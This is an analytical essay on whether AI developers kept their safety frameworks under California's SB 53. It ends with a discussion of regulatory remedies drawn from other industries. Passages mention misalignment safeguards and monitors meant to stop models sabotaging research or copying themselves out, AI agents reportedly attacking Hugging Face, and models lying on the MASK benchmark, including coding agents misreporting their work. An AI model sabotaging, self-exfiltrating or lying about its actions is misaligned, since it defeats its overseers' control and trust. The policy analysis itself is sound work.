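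If a model is rated High in cyber capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security, protection against misuse by customers, and, for large-scale internal deployment, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment." A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. These last safeguards are meant to stop such a model from, for example, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

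The neighboring column, which explains the risk, says that models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this capability as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing them. The safeguards column does not repeat the condition that a model also have this capability.

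To prevent misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built an automated monitor, and had testers spend more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat that monitor. Its protection against misalignment was much weaker. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only asynchronously, so the monitor could not stop an action. The company conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it has to show that its safeguards are sufficient. In a note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the intended meaning was that a model needs misalignment safeguards only if it has long-range autonomy as well as High cyber capability.

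Midas accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. According to Gallagher, so did the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

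The text favors the critics, though not overwhelmingly. Besides the missing condition, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. If a lack of autonomy cancelled the requirement, OpenAI would have little reason to list it as a way to meet the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, also gave the critics' reading, and it is useful evidence because it was written before anyone was arguing over a particular model. Its summary says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which suggests that the framework's wording was not perfectly clear even then.

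OpenAI can answer that the risk column explains the safeguard's purpose, and that the danger described there requires autonomy. It would then be asking readers to follow the rule's purpose instead of its letter, as critics usually ask companies to do. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy gives this reading a little support. There, OpenAI calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category. If that applied to models without such autonomy, the company would also have needed a report for each model it had treated as High in biology.

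But even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and the company had no robust test for that, so it relied on proxies and expert judgment. OpenAI's system card also includes some evidence that the model may have had such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove long-range autonomy, because the center's experts had set up the work and the definition requires a model to act without human direction. Still, OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it.

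The lack of a test stems from OpenAI's 2025 decision to move long-range autonomy from the categories it tracks most closely to a list of research topics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected at the time that autonomy was emerging rapidly and belonged in the most closely tracked categories.

OpenAI could also have fixed the wording earlier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was already planning as though each new model might reach High. It had about two months to lawfully revise the rule by publishing a clearer version and a justification. Instead, it explained what the wording meant in the report that accompanied the model. The case is best described as a dispute over the rule's meaning in which OpenAI has the weaker argument. California's attorney general would neither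 confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI released the model under competitive pressure. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding* notes that it came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Nolan describes it as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. But the disputed safeguard concerns use inside the company. OpenAI could in principle have sold the model on schedule and restricted its own staff's use of it, so going without the safeguard mainly sped up internal work. OpenAI also disclosed both the weakness of its monitoring and its reading of the rule, which a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to do. The evidence is consistent with OpenAI choosing the more convenient reading of an unclear rule, and doesn't show that it thought it was breaking the rule.

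The stronger safeguard was possible to build. OpenAI says that it monitors GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable model, for misalignment in all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and that an alert triggers a security response to interrupt the activity.

### One document for the law, another for everything else

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed, and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its legal framework is a separate plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it outlined on December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is.

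Gallagher calls the legal document significantly thinner than the voluntary one and says it attaches no binding mitigations to its tiers. If so, Anthropic's detailed promises would have no legal force and its legally binding ones would be vague. Bloomberg Government reported that the plan does describe mitigation efforts. Both accounts can be right, because a company can describe a safeguard without promising to use it. Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic to this charge.

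SB 53 does not forbid a developer from putting some of its safety promises in a document separate from its legal framework. The law fines a developer for breaking promises in the framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise putting the ambitious ones elsewhere. A company could take that advice and still intend to keep all its promises. Anthropic's use of two documents therefore shows that it wanted to limit its legal exposure, but not that it planned to do less safety work.

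Voluntary promises may carry more legal risk than this suggests. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the legal framework. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, under a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the court agrees, a developer will be less able to avoid liability by keeping its strongest promises out of its legal framework.

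In May 2026, OpenAI followed Anthropic's approach by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. OpenAI says on its website that the new document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. Each document goes further than the other in some respects.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
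|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| If a model reaches the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
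| Misalignment safeguards for High cyber models used internally | Required for large-scale use, though OpenAI reads in a condition | No specific requirement |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, on conditions | No such clause |

OpenAI's legal document is thinner only in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, but it seldom ties a finding to a particular action. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and decides for itself what is appropriate. The document also contains no counterpart to the sentence at the center of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If the same dispute arose over a new model, critics would find it harder to allege a breach of SB 53, though they could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices.

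In September 2026, Midas made a new allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's legal framework sorts risks into tiers from 1 to 3. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tier for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, adding that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the legal framework explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

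OpenAI says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, to assign each new model a tier in all four risk categories. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, and it calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. It promises to document its assessment results and to publish details when a model launches, but it doesn't specifically promise to publish a tier.

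For cyberattacks, readers lost little information through the omission. OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words that the legal document uses for Tier 3, so anyone can translate one rating into the other.

The charge is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI writes in its legal framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. Midas says the Preparedness Framework has no such assessment. That is correct for the framework's main categories, although self-improvement and several of its research topics overlap with loss of control. OpenAI may have published relevant results under another name. Otherwise, it either left an assessment out of its reports or failed to make the one its legal framework describes, and either could be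 a breach.

California's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI that autumn about cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. But the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) contains no finding on the missing tiers.

The most likely explanation for this omission is that OpenAI's testers kept using the Preparedness Framework while its legal department, which oversees updates to the other document, handled the tiers. If so, this would be similar to what Edelman found among employers, who kept one set of documents for the law and another for making decisions. Competitive pressure doesn't explain the omission well, because adding a tier to a finished report takes minutes, and OpenAI would have saved time only by skipping the assessment itself. The omission also doesn't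 look like an attempt to make Astra seem safe, since OpenAI had just given the model its highest cyber rating.

### xAI and the honesty threshold

xAI's case involves a numerical limit. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding.

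Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, because it acts on a computer instead of only answering questions. This is a good objection if the threshold is meant to prevent loss of control. A coding agent that lies about what it has done can mislead its user, as a chatbot can, and can also leave a hidden flaw in a working program.

Gallagher is the only source for these facts, so they are less certain than those of the OpenAI cases, which OpenAI's own documents largely confirm. If the rule had no exception for coding models, as Gallagher's description implies, xAI broke it and added the exception afterward. If the framework limited the test to certain kinds of model, xAI's exception is a contested reading of the rule.

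xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" just below the threshold, but it can only have passed if 49% is the share of lies. The model then met the rule by one percentage point. That margin means little, because a benchmark score depends partly on chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lies 51% of the time would score below 50% about one time in four. If a developer tried five such versions, each on fresh questions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 78%.

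Nobody has shown that xAI did this, and a single score of 49% is weak evidence of it, since some developers who test honestly will score just inside any limit. Scores between 48% and 50% over many releases would be much stronger evidence. A better rule would fix in advance how many attempts count, or require scores to clear the limit by more than the likely error.

The threshold also raises the problem Bromley and Powell describe, because a company could follow this rule perfectly and still release a model that lies in nearly half of MASK's tests. Those tests put models under pressure to lie, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

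Both models came out before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have fined xAI under it for either. The coding model came out so soon after the framework that xAI had probably already planned the release. The timing suggests that the new rule had little influence on the launch, but it doesn't show whether xAI ignored the rule or sincerely thought it irrelevant.

### Google and the earlier model's tests

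On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing time on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

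Midas asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these had confirmed the model was safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own report. Midas inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model from the start, and that people had used the model for seven days before its safety report existed.

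That inference is plausible, but it rests on timing and test scores. Some of the improvement may have come from extra computing time. Under Google's rule, however, the cause should not matter much, because a system that more than doubles its score has materially improved, whether engineers changed the model or let it think for longer. The higher score is a reason to test Deep Think again, but it doesn't show that the system was dangerous. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles and does not measure whether a model can help with a weapon.

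If Google's additional evaluations were thorough and came before the launch, the company did the safety work and, at most, failed to publish it on time. SB 53 also requires a report for substantially modified versions of old models, so publishing seven days late could be a breach even if the tests had served their purpose. If the evaluations were superficial, that is a bigger problem than the delay. Google said they confirmed the model was safe but gave no details of what it tested, so its statement doesn't show whether they were thorough.

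Relying on earlier tests is often reasonable, because developers make many small changes and repeating every test after each one would take safety staff away from more useful work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, versions derived from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. But the developer itself decides whether the increase is significant, before running the tests that would measure it.

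OpenAI's legal framework has a similar provision for models covered by European law. Every six months, OpenAI will consider whether to update its safety report on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a product about to become outdated, but it also lets a company skip updates more often if it releases models faster.

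Google could have benefited a lot from a week's lead, but also from an orderly launch in which one product happened to come before another. The case gives no good way to tell which was the motive. It does show that such a rule is hard for outsiders to apply when only the company knows which model is running.

### Changing the rule

A developer can also replace a rule that has become too demanding, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause. Gallagher considers this the most important case because current laws cannot prevent it. Anthropic's defense, as Karnofsky gave it, is that the old commitments were badly designed.

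Anthropic's revision was lawful, so an authority has nothing to rule on. SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes applies only to a developer's legal framework. Anthropic's legal framework was a separate compliance document, so the company could abandon its best-known safety promise without amending anything the law required it to keep, though it did explain the change publicly.

The evidence on motive is better here than in the other cases because Anthropic's chief science officer pointed to the company's competitors. This is also the most clearly lawful of the cases, so a regulator that looked only for breaches would miss the clearest sign of competitive pressure.

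OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. None of the charges against OpenAI relied on this clause.

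There is a sensible argument for it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model may prevent few attacks while inconveniencing many legitimate users.

But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of its least careful competitor. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and Alder, the invented developer from earlier, scores 80 when its rival Birch releases a dangerous model with a score of 30. Alder could drop to 31 and still be more protective than Birch. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and Alder itself would judge whether it was met. That judgment is easier to get wrong when safeguards are relaxed in small steps. If each relaxation raised the risk by 5%, Alder might reasonably call each one insignificant, but ten in a row would raise it by 63%.

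The clause also changes what counts as a violation. It can allow a developer to weaken its safeguards to keep up with a rival, which would otherwise break the developer's framework and, if that framework were the one required by law, risk a fine. The main protection against abuse is that OpenAI must announce when it is using the clause, so customers or regulators can object.

Yet rivals' conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't use the clause. When OpenAI's internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company has them consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what safeguards other companies appear to use. In this ordinary review, OpenAI has no separate duty to disclose that a competitor's weak safeguards affected the judgment. Unless OpenAI mentioned this in its published reasoning, outsiders would learn only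 that the company had found its own safeguards sufficient.

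## How do regulators distinguish a corrected violation from a changed structure?

A regulator that proves a breach still has to decide what the company must do about it. It could make Alder run the test it skipped. It could also require Alder to find out why nobody ran the test, or to change the conditions that made skipping it profitable. Regulators in older industries have often faced this choice, and several have written rules that distinguish correcting a violation from addressing its causes.

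### Fixing a fault and removing its cause

Quality standards for manufacturers contain the most precise wording. ISO 9000, which defines the terms used in ISO's quality standards, describes a correction as "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", where a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. A corrective action is "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence". If a factory finds a batch of cracked syringes, throwing them away is a correction. Replacing the worn mold that cracked them is a corrective action because it prevents the same cracks in the next batch.

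Companies certify their quality systems under a companion standard, ISO 9001, which explains how to trace a fault to its cause. The company must first control the problem and deal with its consequences. It must then consider whether to remove the cause, so that the problem "does not recur or occur elsewhere". To do this, it reviews what went wrong, determines the causes and looks for similar faults. It must later check whether any corrective action worked. A revision was due in September 2026, but ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes it as mainly editorial and says that ISO 9000 remains the reference for definitions.

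US law requires medical device makers to take these steps. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect on February 2, 2026, and incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the quality standard for medical devices. Clause 8.5.2 of that standard requires a manufacturer to "take action to eliminate the cause of nonconformities in order to prevent recurrence". The manufacturer must act without undue delay and in proportion to the effects of the nonconformity, and must verify that the change does not make the device less safe. Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) notes that the regulation also incorporates the definitions in ISO 9000:2015. American device law therefore now distinguishes a correction from a corrective action.

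Root-cause analysis is the step between correcting a violation and changing the structure behind it. Investigators keep asking why something happened until they find a cause worth removing. Suppose Alder investigates its skipped test. The biology team didn't run the test because it ran out of time. It ran out of time because a manager moved the launch forward by three weeks. He did so because Birch had announced a launch date and his bonus depended on getting to market first.

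Alder could stop at any of these answers. If it blames the lack of time, it will hire more testers. If it blames the manager's decision, it might give the safety team a veto over launch dates. If it blames the bonus, it will have to change how it pays managers, which is harder and more likely to meet resistance. ISO 9001 requires action "appropriate to the effects" of the fault, but it doesn't specify how far back the investigation must go. A company that investigates itself therefore has a reason to settle on a cause that is easy to remove.

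A corrective action removes a cause that the company controls, but much of the competitive pressure on Alder comes from outside. Even the most thorough investigation could not stop Birch from announcing launch dates. A structural change, such as a new bonus scheme or a safety veto, would make a violation less attractive even when nobody is inspecting. Extra testers would help Alder meet its deadlines, but it would still have the same reason to skip the test whenever the testers fell behind.

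### Orders about conduct and orders about structure

Competition authorities make a similar distinction when they decide what to require of a company that has broken the law or wants to merge with another. A conduct remedy, also called a behavioral remedy, sets rules for how a firm behaves but leaves its structure unchanged. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, how large it may grow or who controls it. The usual example is a divestiture, in which the firm must sell part of its business.

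In the European Union, Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission impose "any behavioural or structural remedies" that are proportionate to an infringement and necessary to end it effectively. The Commission can choose a structural remedy only "where there is no equally effective behavioural remedy", or where an equally effective one would burden the company more. Under the regulation's twelfth recital, altering a company's existing structure is proportionate only if there is a substantial risk of "a lasting or repeated infringement that derives from the very structure of the undertaking" (the business).

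Under the recital, the remedy depends on why the company broke the rule and whether it is likely to do so again, which is almost exactly the central question of this debate. The Commission is revising the regulation, and the European consumer organization BEUC, in *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), asks the Commission to clarify which remedies it can order. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission did not expect member states to agree on a new text before 2027, so the 2003 wording should still apply.

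American merger guidance started from the opposite preference. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Policy Guide to Merger Remedies* (2004) included the heading "Structural remedies are preferred" and gave as the reason that they are "relatively clean and certain". The European Commission took a similar view of mergers in 2001, partly because a sale needs no long-term monitoring. Its more cautious rule in Article 7 applies to companies that have committed an infringement.

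Kwoka and Moss, in *Behavioral Merger Remedies* (2011), criticize conduct remedies for requiring a merged firm to act "in a manner inconsistent with its own profit-maximizing incentives". The firm keeps the structure that makes the forbidden behavior profitable, so an authority has to watch it closely for years.

In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let the defense company Northrop Grumman, one of four able to supply the US government with missile systems, buy Orbital ATK, the largest supplier of the solid rocket motors those missiles need. After the merger, Northrop could have gained an advantage by refusing to sell motors to its three competitors. The FTC required it to keep selling to them and to put a firewall between its motor business and the rest of the company, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights*. The order prohibited Northrop from favoring its own missiles but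 did not remove the incentive to do so, which the merger had created.

The Department's 2004 guide also warned that a firm may evade a remedy's "spirit" while keeping to its letter. For example, a firm that must not raise its price might cut the quality of its product instead. Alder similarly ran its required test but cut the staff who watch for misuse. The guide listed three other problems with conduct remedies. Officials must pay to monitor the firm, the order may prohibit behavior that would have helped customers, and the firm may be unable to adapt when the market changes.

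Conduct orders also usually expire. The Department of Justice's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020) points out that a merger changes a firm's incentives indefinitely, so a temporary order cannot cure a lasting harm. Once the order ends, the firm can act on those incentives again.

None of this guidance is now in force. In 2011 the Department replaced the 2004 guide with one more favorable to conduct remedies. In 2018 it withdrew the 2011 guide and reinstated the 2004 one. It then issued the 2020 manual, which it withdrew in April 2022. *Merger Control 2026*, a legal practice guide from Chambers, still describes the manual as withdrawn.

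The preference for structural remedies outlasted the documents, at least for a while. In *DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon* (2025), Rinner, then a senior official in the Antitrust Division, called structural remedies an "efficient default" but not a strict rule. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) counts eleven structural remedies, one behavioral and one mixed from January 2025 to March 2026. By November 2026, both federal agencies were signaling that they were again open to behavioral remedies, according to Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026). An agency may prefer behavioral remedies because they are easier to negotiate, so the change in policy does not refute the argument about incentives.

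Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Twelve states sued to block Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, then settled in September 2026. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that Paramount promised to release 30 films a year in theaters. If it misses its targets, it faces financial penalties and may also have to sell some assets. The promise concerns conduct, but the possible sale gives Paramount a much stronger reason to keep it.

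Antitrust remedies would need some adjustment to work for AI safety. A divestiture is meant to create another competitor, but competition is part of what pushes developers to neglect safety. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams raises the chance of disaster. Splitting Alder into two companies would therefore change the structure but could increase the pressure to neglect safety.

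### What prosecutors look for inside a company

Prosecutors often try to change how a company makes decisions without changing what it owns. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells federal prosecutors what to examine when deciding whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. A compliance program consists of the policies, staff and controls a company uses to prevent its employees from breaking the law.

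In the September 2024 edition, prosecutors start by asking whether the program is "well designed", whether it is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", and whether it works "in practice". They are also supposed to distinguish a real program from a "paper program", similar to the equal opportunity offices that Edelman found did not affect employers' hiring.

The detailed questions are more useful than the general ones. Prosecutors ask, for example, about deals that the company "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized" because its compliance staff objected. The same question would help a regulator assess Alder. If its safety team has tested twelve models and never delayed or changed a release, the tests may have no effect on decisions, or all twelve models may have been safe. The regulator would need to see what the testers reported each time to tell which.

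Root-cause analysis is central to the guidance. Prosecutors consider whether the company identified why the misconduct happened, whether earlier audits or complaints had revealed the problem, and what the company changed as a result. They don't treat one violation as proof that the whole program failed, because no program can prevent every violation.

The guidance has a separate section on pay, under which prosecutors ask whether the company has considered how its bonuses affect compliance, and whether it has ever denied a promotion or recovered pay because of misconduct. In 2023 the Department's Criminal Division went further and began a three-year pilot program. Companies that settled with it had to include compliance criteria in their bonus systems, and they could reduce their fines by recovering pay from employees involved in wrongdoing. If Alder's manager expected to lose last year's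 bonus for skipping a test, he would have less reason to move the launch forward, however much the company stood to gain.

Prosecutors ask these questions only when they have a potential criminal case. SB 53 sets civil penalties, so a developer that merely skipped a promised test would not normally face the questions. A state attorney general could still use them when investigating a developer or negotiating a settlement.

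The legal scholar Brandon Garrett's 2007 article *Structural Reform Prosecution* named a kind of settlement in which prosecutors agree to delay or drop charges if a company reforms itself, often by appointing compliance officers and accepting an outside monitor. Garrett was concerned that prosecutors were redesigning companies with little supervision from judges. His later book *Too Big to Jail* found that only about a quarter of the agreements he studied required an independent monitor.

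Garrett's "structural" reforms vary widely in how much they would change a company's incentives. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG settled a criminal case over illegal tax shelters. It paid $456 million and agreed to permanent restrictions on its tax business, including closing the practice that advised wealthy individuals. Those restrictions removed much of the opportunity to profit from selling such shelters again. A company that settles by adding a training course has also made an internal reform, but its employees can still gain as much from a violation as before.

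### Facebook's settlement

In 2012 the FTC finalized an order against Facebook, which it had accused of deceiving users about their privacy. For 20 years, the order required Facebook to avoid misleading statements about privacy and get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond what their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and have an outsider assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and found that the program's controls worked effectively from early 2015 to early 2017.

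In 2018 Facebook disclosed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, mostly through a quiz app that their friends had installed. The FTC investigated and alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, in part by not adequately telling users who chose to share information only with friends that apps used by those friends could collect it too.

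Facebook settled with the FTC in July 2019 for $5 billion. The previous record penalty for violating an FTC privacy order was the $22.5 million Google paid in 2012. The settlement also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove the committee's members alone. Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify regularly that the company was following the order, and a false certification could expose them to civil and criminal penalties.

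The FTC's commissioners approved the $5 billion settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. In his dissent, Rohit Chopra wrote that it made "no meaningful changes to the company's structure or financial incentives". Facebook could go on earning its money by collecting data and using it to target advertisements. He also objected that the FTC had not established how much Facebook gained from the alleged violations, so nobody could tell whether the $5 billion exceeded those gains. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, doubted that the terms would deter Facebook. She wanted limits on how it collected and used data, and would have preferred to sue both the company and Zuckerberg.

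The majority replied that the settlement was better than anything the FTC could reasonably expect to win in court. They stressed that it ended Zuckerberg's unchecked control over privacy decisions. In their view, the FTC's job was to enforce existing law, and Congress should decide whether Facebook's business model was acceptable.

The two sides were partly talking about different incentives. Chopra focused on what Facebook gained from using data (G in the formula for the incentive to violate), which the settlement did little to reduce. The majority focused on who made the decisions and what those people could lose personally. Decision rights are part of a company's structure, so the settlement did change the structure, though perhaps not much, since Zuckerberg still controlled most of the shareholder votes and could influence who sat on the board.

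The size of the fine doesn't settle the disagreement either. The $5 billion was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook's shares rose when the press first reported the amount, which critics took as proof that the fine was too small. But the company had told investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise mainly shows that investors had feared a larger one.

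In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also failed to comply fully with the new order. It said the independent assessor had found gaps in the privacy program, and proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to stop the proceeding. The allegations, if true, support the dissenters' prediction, but they are weaker evidence than a court's finding. The order may still have made violations less common, but outsiders can't tell because they can't observe how Meta would have behaved without it.

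### Wells Fargo's limit on growth

The Federal Reserve took a different approach to Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. For years the bank had pushed branch employees toward a goal of selling eight products to each household. Staff who missed their sales targets risked losing their jobs, and many opened accounts without customers' knowledge. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million over as many as two million unauthorized accounts, an estimate it later raised to 3.5 million. It had already fired about 5,300 employees.

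Firing those employees and refunding customers were corrections. The following month the bank removed the sales targets, which was a corrective action and also a structural change, because branch staff no longer gained by opening false accounts. But in 2017 the bank admitted that it had charged hundreds of thousands of car-loan customers for insurance they did not need. This suggested that the sales targets were only part of a wider management failure.

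In February 2018 the Federal Reserve prohibited Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank had improved its governance and risk management to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction. The bank also agreed to replace four board members that year. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

Unlike a fine, the cap cost Wells Fargo more the longer its problems lasted. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew 58% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. If Wells Fargo had grown half as fast, it would have ended 2024 with roughly $570 billion more in assets. At a profit of 1% of assets, which is typical for a large bank, those would have earned $5.7 billion a year. The fines of 2016 were about a thirtieth of that, and the $3 billion the bank paid in 2020 to settle federal investigations of the false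 accounts was about half.

These figures are rough, since the bank might have grown more slowly for other reasons, but they show why its leaders took the cap seriously. The bank could not grow until it satisfied its regulator, so better risk management became a way to make money.

It is harder to say how much the cap achieved, because the bank dropped its sales targets before the Federal Reserve acted, hired a new chief executive in 2019, and was under several other regulatory orders at the same time. The cap ended in June 2025, so only the changes the bank made in the meantime and the fear of another cap can now keep it from returning to its old practices.

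Applying this example to AI also requires care because Wells Fargo's managers set the sales targets themselves and could remove them, whereas Alder cannot end its competition with Birch. A limit on Alder's growth would punish it for skipping the test and might deter Birch from doing the same. But Birch would also gain some of Alder's customers, which would give Alder an even stronger reason to hurry once the limit ended.

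### The case against structural remedies

Structural remedies can harm people who did nothing wrong. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed the cap on Wells Fargo so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Without that exception, the cap would have hurt some businesses that needed the money. An order to withdraw an AI model would also affect hospitals or software companies that had built products on it.

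These remedies also fail fairly often. Kwoka and Moss, who generally favor them, cite a 1999 FTC study that found only a minority of remedies fully restored the competition lost in a merger. The seller has a reason to offer weak assets to a weak buyer, and the authority knows less than either of them about what the assets are worth. The FTC improved its methods, and in a 2017 study it judged that every divestiture of a complete business had succeeded, as had about 70% of divestitures of selected assets.

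A regulator may also mistake an accident for a sign of bad incentives. Suppose a structural remedy costs a firm and its customers 500. The remedy prevents future breaches that would cost the public 1,000 if incentives caused the original breach, but prevents nothing if that breach was an accident. The remedy is then worth imposing only if the regulator is more than 50% confident that incentives caused the breach.

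Suppose the regulator starts with a confidence of 30%. It also knows that firms with bad incentives break the rule again within five years 80% of the time, compared with 20% for other firms. If this firm does so, the regulator's confidence should rise to 63%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The remedy was too drastic after one breach but is justified after two, which is a good reason to reserve structural remedies for repeat offenders in most cases. Five years without a breach would reduce the regulator's confidence to about 10%, but only if the firm had faced the same temptation throughout. The argument for waiting for a second breach is weaker when that breach could cause a catastrophe. If the harm prevented were 10,000 instead of 1,000, a confidence of just over 5% would be enough to justify the remedy.

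Officials could also abuse the power to restructure companies. For example, an official who dislikes an AI company's politics could use a minor breach as an excuse to demand changes to its management. Rinner promised that the Antitrust Division would not threaten lawsuits to pursue goals "clearly beyond the law". Limits such as those in Article 7 reduce the risk of abuse by tying the remedy to the infringement.

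Judges are often reluctant to redesign companies. In 2000 a federal judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although she had found the company held an illegal monopoly. She instead ordered Google to make its tools work with a rival standard and to stop favoring its own products in certain auctions, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A monitor and a technical committee will oversee Google for six years.

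Brinkema did consider whether Google would have a reason to obey, and pointed to private lawsuits against the company as an additional incentive. In the formula, these lawsuits increase L, the losses that a violator expects apart from the fine. A conduct remedy can work if something else makes disobedience expensive, though Google will have less to fear from these lawsuits once they end.

### What AI regulators can order

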